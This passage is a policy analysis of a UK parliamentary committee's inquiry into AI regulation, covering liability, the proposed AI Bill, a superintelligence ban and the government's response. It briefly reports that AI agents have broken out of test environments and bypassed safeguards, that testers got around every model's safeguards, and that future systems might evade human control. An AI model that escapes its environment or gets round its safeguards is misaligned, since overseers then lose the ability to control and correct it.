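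### Who pays when AI gets it wrong

The committee struggled to get a clear answer about liability. The chief constable of West Midlands Police had just stepped down after his force relied on a false AI output about a football match that had never taken place. The model belonged to one of Google's competitors. Baroness Kennedy, a barrister and Labour peer, asked Walden whom people should sue in such cases.

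Walden talked about watermarks that identify AI-generated images, and the notice in Google's chatbot Gemini that it may make mistakes. Kennedy asked again, giving the example of an accountant who uses AI and wrongly tells a client that they owe £5,000 in tax. Walden said the bodies overseeing each profession should issue guidance. Swallow said the problem was false information, not images. Walden replied that different actors should bear different responsibilities, and that it seemed unreasonable to blame the developer, or even the deployer, for content that a user had created and spread in breach of the rules. Kennedy asked why the companies that make the profit shouldn't be responsible, and Walden said it depended on the harm.

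A month later, Chakrabarti asked Meta and Microsoft about cases where a model gives someone bad legal advice or encourages them towards suicide. Badanes said that responsibility should follow "meaningful control", and gave the example of a fraudster who uses AI to write phishing messages. Sherman described Meta's safeguards. When Chakrabarti repeated the question, Sherman said he wouldn't feel comfortable giving a view on the right legal framework, but that a court would need to consider who had been best placed to prevent the harm.

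Walden and Badanes both chose easy cases, in which the user is the wrongdoer. The accountant's client and the person who asked for legal advice did nothing wrong, and in cases like theirs the companies' own principle supports the campaigners more than the companies acknowledged. An employer controls how its staff use a CV-screening tool, but not the data that the developer trained it on. If the bias came from that data, the "meaningful control" principle would make the developer responsible, which is roughly what Hooper and Lefley had argued.

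Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee and joined the hearings as a guest, asked Walden whether a language model will give true answers. Walden said that Google aims for "high-quality" answers based on facts. "I say truth, you say quality," Onwurah replied. Sherman and Badanes said more directly that they couldn't guarantee true answers.

### Consistent rules across borders

Meta and Microsoft both wanted governments to make their rules more consistent. Badanes said that large companies can cope with differing national laws, but that a patchwork may fail to reduce the risks the laws all target. Sherman explained that Meta doesn't build separate models for the UK and France, so it needs a single approach to model design. It can adapt other things more easily. For example, UK law gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them, and Meta made its tools for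 this available worldwide.

The companies said little about how strict they wanted consistent rules to be. Badanes came closest when Sir Desmond Swayne asked for recommendations, proposing "interoperable risk-based obligations" for high-impact and highly capable systems, as well as labels showing where content came from. Sherman suggested joint technical work by governments' AI safety institutes and more representative training data. Walden wanted to keep the UK's sector-based approach but add explicit references to human rights. Lord Alton had asked all three to name a country whose regulation of AI already protects human rights well, but none did.

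### The Minister's case

In a written answer on 4 March 2026, Narayan described the government's approach to AI regulation as "proportionate" and supportive of growth. He had defended it at length a week earlier, in the second 25 February transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He argued that existing law already applies to AI, that sector regulators know their fields, that AI is best regulated where people use it, and that new legislation should follow a demonstrated need.

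Narayan said that an organisation has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or an older statistical method such as linear regression. Chakrabarti pointed out that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities. Narayan replied that equality law covers private bodies, particularly employers. That law deals with discrimination but not with the other rights in the Act. Lord Murray, a Conservative peer, asked whether the courts and regulators could handle harm on the scale that AI makes possible. Narayan said he worried that automation would help offenders faster than it helped those trying to stop them, which put his view on enforcement close to Naik's and Lefley's.

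Onwurah challenged the claim about sector regulators. Her committee's predecessor had asked in 2023 for an analysis of the gaps between them, and she asked whether the government had completed it. Narayan, the Minister for AI, said that he hadn't seen a single review of gaps across AI, and that the government looked at particular harms instead. He couldn't say whether regulators outside his department had done their own reviews. He wasn't responsible for AI in public services, and didn't know what powers the Government Digital Service had to enforce its standards on other departments. Regulators may know their own fields very well, but this doesn't help with harms that fall between them, and Narayan couldn't say who was looking for those.

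Chakrabarti challenged the claim that AI is best regulated at the point of use, asking which regulators could block a dangerous system before its release. Narayan cited the legal conditions for automated decision-making, but organisations apply those conditions themselves, without needing a regulator's permission. He added that AI was more like the internet than medicine, and that AISI tests the most advanced models before release.

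Onwurah noted that AISI, in its December 2025 report, had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. She asked if the government would put the institute on a statutory footing. Narayan saw no need, because no other body in the world had such good access to unreleased models. His answer is reasonable as long as developers cooperate. He also said that AISI had changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" to reflect its growing work on national security, a focus that makes it unlikely to detect a biased hiring tool.

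Narayan's best evidence supported his claim that legislation should follow need. The government had noticed that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, and had quickly sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring them in. But this approach depends on somebody noticing the problem, and Murray reminded him that it had taken pressure from NGOs to expose discriminatory results from a benefit fraud algorithm in 2024. Narayan said he couldn't remember whether the algorithm was AI or linear regression, though by his own argument the distinction makes no legal difference. A government that waits for evidence of harm will tend to miss the cases Lefley described, in which people never learn that software was involved.

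Swayne asked what was stopping the UK from ratifying the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. Narayan saw no significant obstacle, only a lot of work, and said it was still an open question whether the UK would extend the treaty's obligations across the private sector. The three regulators had told the committee that the treaty mostly brings existing standards together, and Malcolm didn't expect it to change the ICO's powers much. Ruiz Diaz had hoped that ratification would force the government to act, but it may require little of ministers if they leave out most private companies.

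The sharpest disagreement with the campaigners was over automated decision-making. Narayan didn't accept Carlo's view that the Data (Use and Access) Act had "decimated" people's protections. He said it had removed no rights, because the main safeguards were still in place. Murray asked how anyone monitors these safeguards, and how people can complain if an organisation doesn't provide them. Narayan said the monitoring was outside his "realm of understanding", and promised to write to the committee about both questions.

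## The committee's recommendations and the response to them

Narayan, the Minister for AI, had told the committee that new legislation should follow a demonstrated need. The committee concluded that the need existed. Its report has 233 paragraphs and ends with 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations, by Rijo's count.

### The committee's argument

In its press release, the Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the UK laws that could cover AI mostly apply once a system is in use, which leaves responsibility with the user rather than the designer. It said developers also have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and money and are worse placed to spot a risk. According to the committee, regulators can't step in earlier because they have no power to test a system before release or to stop its release.

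People affected by an AI system often don't know that AI was involved, and nobody may be able to explain why it produced a particular result. One system can also process a huge number of cases quickly, so a fault can harm many people before anyone notices. The law therefore fails to prevent or remedy the harm.

The claim about regulators is the best supported, because the regulators confirmed it. Computer Weekly reported that the regulators' powers cover only the deployment of AI and particular uses of it. The claim about timing is a little too broad, since data protection law also applies to developers that train models on personal data. The technology companies helped the committee's case on liability by declining to say when a developer should pay.

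None of this depends on how common the harms are, which most of the witnesses couldn't show. A gap in the law is still a gap if it affects few people, but the number affected matters a lot in deciding how much regulation is worth paying for.

### What the Bill would contain

The committee wants an AI Bill that gives full effect to the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe treaty that the UK has signed but not ratified. The Bill would:

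- sort AI systems and models by risk, with light requirements for uses such as shopping, planning social events and simple administrative tasks;
- ban some uses outright, including subliminal techniques, "emotional inference" and "inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data", after a public consultation on the details;
- require prior approval before anyone supplies or uses a system that poses a high risk to human rights;
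- place a due diligence duty on everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system, graded by their role and by how serious the risk is;
- make organisations tell people when they use AI that could significantly affect them, and explain what they use it for;
- strengthen the rules on automated decision-making, so that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" doesn't count as meaningful involvement;
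- create a single independent regulator that can write codes of practice, punish wrongdoing and take systems off the market.

These measures deal with different parts of the problem, so a government that didn't want the whole Bill could still adopt some of them. The duty to tell people when AI is used would probably cost the least, and most of the other protections are hard to use without it.

Prior approval is the biggest change, and it depends heavily on the regulator's funding. An underfunded regulator that investigates complaints misses some harms, but if it has to approve products, it also keeps companies waiting, including those with good products. The EHRC's frozen budget makes underfunding a concern.

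The committee discussed the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no statutory power, separately from the new regulator, which would have legal powers. AISI has many of the people who know how to test advanced models, so the regulator would have to borrow its staff or compete with it for specialists. Because AISI focuses on security, someone else would have to test ordinary workplace software for bias.

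### A worker wrongly flagged for discipline

The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about several harms, including AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Suppose a warehouse company buys software that reads scanner logs and flags possible misconduct. A small software company built it on a large developer's foundation model. The software flags a packer because her scanner was idle for 25 minutes while she helped an injured colleague. Her manager glances at the flag and gives her a final written warning.

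At present she may never learn that software started the process. If the warning counts as an automated decision with a significant effect on her, the warehouse has to tell her and let her contest it, but the warehouse will say that her manager made the decision. A warning usually gives her no claim at an employment tribunal unless she can show discrimination or another specific breach. If the warehouse dismissed her and she had worked there long enough, she could claim unfair dismissal, but only against the warehouse. The Human Rights Act doesn't bind a private warehouse.

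The warehouse carries most of the legal risk, although it can't inspect the model and may have signed terms that limit what it can recover from its supplier. The foundation model's developer has probably never heard of the packer and owes her very little beyond any duties under data protection law.

Under the committee's proposals, the warehouse would have to tell its staff about the software. The manager's glance wouldn't count as meaningful involvement, so the packer should be able to get a proper human review. She could also complain to the new regulator. However, knowing what the software is for wouldn't by itself explain why it flagged her, and the regulator might not award compensation.

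The warehouse would have to check the product before using it, for example by asking how often the flags are wrong. If the law treated disciplinary software as high-risk, which seems likely, the software company would also need approval before selling it. The foundation model's developer might have a lighter duty, such as testing for known weaknesses and telling its customers about them.

This example doesn't quite fit the committee's view that developers are powerful and deployers are weak. The small software company is best placed to prevent the error, because it decided that an idle scanner was a sign of misconduct. Duties graded by role could deal with this if the Bill defined the roles well. The Bill would also need to stop the large developer from avoiding responsibility by forbidding customers to use its model for employment decisions and then blaming the software company for breaking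 the terms.

### The ban on very powerful systems

Most of the inquiry was about equality, privacy and remedies, but the proposed bans go well beyond those subjects. Rijo quotes the committee's proposal to prohibit anyone from developing or providing "very powerful AI systems" that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade effective human control. The committee gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence as examples. Yampolskiy, the most worried of the witnesses, had asked for a ban on superintelligence only until somebody could show how to control it.

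It isn't clear what would trigger the ban. The wording could cover all AGI, on the assumption that it is dangerous, or only systems that actually pose the risk. On the narrower reading, a developer could continue its work by arguing that its system was controllable. AGI also has no agreed definition, and on some definitions it may be close, given Mollick's evidence about how well models already do professional tasks.

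The phrase about evading control, by contrast, may already cover too much. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. Read literally, the ban might apply to systems that people use now.

A ban on development also has to take effect before the dangerous system exists, so somebody would have to act on a warning sign, such as the computing power a company uses or the skills its current models show. The committee left the exact list of bans to public consultation and prefers broad principles in statute, with the details in codes of practice. Whoever wrote the codes would therefore have a lot of say over which research could continue. That would presumably be the new regulator, although ministers would probably get involved in a decision with such large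 consequences for security and the economy.

Alex Sobel introduced a separate, more specific bill on 8 September 2026, the day before he became the committee's chair. The campaign group ControlAI drew it up, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The text Sobel introduced may differ from this draft.

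Testing whether a system meets that definition could be dangerous, so the draft also restricts "precursors". The Secretary of State would have to set precautions to stop developers from materially improving certain skills in their models, including cyberattack and manipulation. Companies would commit an offence if they tried to automate much of AI research without a person approving the aims and methods before each important stage. The maximum penalty would be life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

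This draft is much clearer about who decides than the committee's recommendation is, but it could cover a lot of ordinary work. A model that gets better at programming will often get better at hacking too. Under the draft, a court would presume that a material improvement of this kind created a substantial risk of superintelligence, and the developer could be guilty if it hadn't taken that risk seriously.

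### Growth, overlap and vague wording

Ministers have mostly treated AI as a source of growth, and a law like this could drive companies away or slow them down. The committee replied that low-risk systems would face few requirements and that the Bill shouldn't place unjustified burdens on businesses. It added that its proposals needn't compromise growth "where it can be done safely", a concession that some growth would have to be given up. It also quoted a witness who said, "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights", but that won't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree.

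*Guardrails for growth* has a better reply. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual UK labour productivity growth over the next decade, and argues that people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it. This fits Birtwistle's evidence that regulation would make people more comfortable with AI. But it doesn't show that prior approval is worth the legal fees and delay, which a large developer can absorb but which might put the small software company in the warehouse example out of business.

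The new regulator could also interfere with the work of existing ones. The ICO already enforces the rules on automated decision-making and the EHRC enforces the Equality Act, so a biased disciplinary tool could concern both of them and the new body. The committee responds that the present system is already confused, with many regulators and no coordination, and that the new body would be a central point of contact. This would help people who don't know where to complain. Parliament would still have to decide who leads an investigation, and whether two regulators could fine a company for the same failure.

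Critics have a stronger case on the wording. A company can tell very little from a ban on "inappropriate" profiling about whether its product is legal. The committee's preference for broad principles makes sense for due diligence, because a regulator can update a code of practice faster than Parliament can amend an Act, and health and safety law has worked much like this since the 1970s. It makes less sense for a ban, because companies need to know in advance what they can't build.

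The definition of AI is also loose. The committee cited a House of Commons Library description of AI as technologies that perform cognitive functions typically associated with humans, such as reasoning and learning. Lawyers could dispute whether that includes a simple scoring tool like the police's Gangs Matrix.

### The EU AI Act as a starting point

The committee thought the EU's AI Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for the due diligence duties, with changes to suit the UK. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission (2025) gave 2 August 2027 as the date for full roll-out. Like the committee's scheme, the Act sorts systems by risk and puts duties on both developers and deployers. The Commission's example is a company that develops a CV-screening tool and a bank that uses it. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI there,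 so many British developers have to follow it anyway. A similar UK law would therefore cost them less than an entirely new one.

The EU bans AI that infers emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, whereas the committee's wording has no such limits. The EU doesn't ban AGI or superintelligence, but it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It classes software that monitors workers' behaviour as high-risk but lets the developers check their own compliance. If the committee means that a regulator must approve each high-risk system, the UK would be stricter than the EU.

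In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as employment, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It also proposed simpler paperwork for mid-sized companies, less registration, and central oversight of systems built on general-purpose models. There is therefore little experience yet of how well the high-risk rules work, which are the ones the committee would most want to adopt.

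### The response

The government rejected a ban on superintelligence shortly before the committee published its own proposal. In a letter dated 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill and to seek an international agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. It was still exploring future interventions, according to *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, from the news digest BriefTea. The government was responding to the letter, not to the committee, whose report came out three days later. But because it rejected a ban on superintelligence, it is unlikely to accept the committee's proposed ban, which might also cover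 AGI.

The government had also turned down an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous AI. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relayed a BBC report, said this was because blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument against a superintelligence ban in the UK alone, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, although Google DeepMind is based in London. It doesn't apply to most of the committee's other proposals. For example, if a regulator stopped British employers from using faulty disciplinary software, British workers would benefit whatever other countries did.

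Sobel's private member's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Pinsent Masons points out that such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time.

The government's reply to the committee was due on 14 November. Privacy International noted in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed "with no commitments". The government had apparently still not replied by early December. Ministers promise to reply within two months only when possible, so the delay alone is weak evidence of what they think.

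On 17 November, representatives of ten organisations wrote to Burnham and Narayan to complain about the silence. They asked for a Bill with duties across the life of an AI system, bans, a properly funded regulator and ratification of the Framework Convention, and for no exemptions that would weaken people's protection. They didn't mention superintelligence. Four of the ten organisations (Glitch, Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE and Privacy International) had given oral evidence to the inquiry, so the letter is better evidence that the committee satisfied its witnesses than that it persuaded anyone new.

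*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, is more significant. The business committee has a Labour majority and oversees one of the two departments in which Narayan is a minister. It started from growth rather than human rights, but it agreed with the human rights committee that AISI can't rely on developers' goodwill. It listed ten gaps in the UK's rules, including inadequate liability and redress and the lack of powers to access models and halt their deployment. It also thought a legal duty on developers to prevent harm might be necessary, which is close to the due diligence duty.

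The two committees differ mainly on scope. The business committee focused on the most advanced models, so many of its proposals wouldn't cover the warehouse software. It also said no single approach would be enough, and asked the government to explain how existing and new laws would work together.

Burnham set out his own position on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, and that humans must always keep control. This is close to the fear behind the committee's proposed ban, but Burnham wants to deal with it through an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". He proposed four guardrails:

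- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four mentions discrimination, privacy or redress. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, so their cooperation remains voluntary. He promised to pass one Bill, on cyber security, but it would not help the packer with a final written warning.
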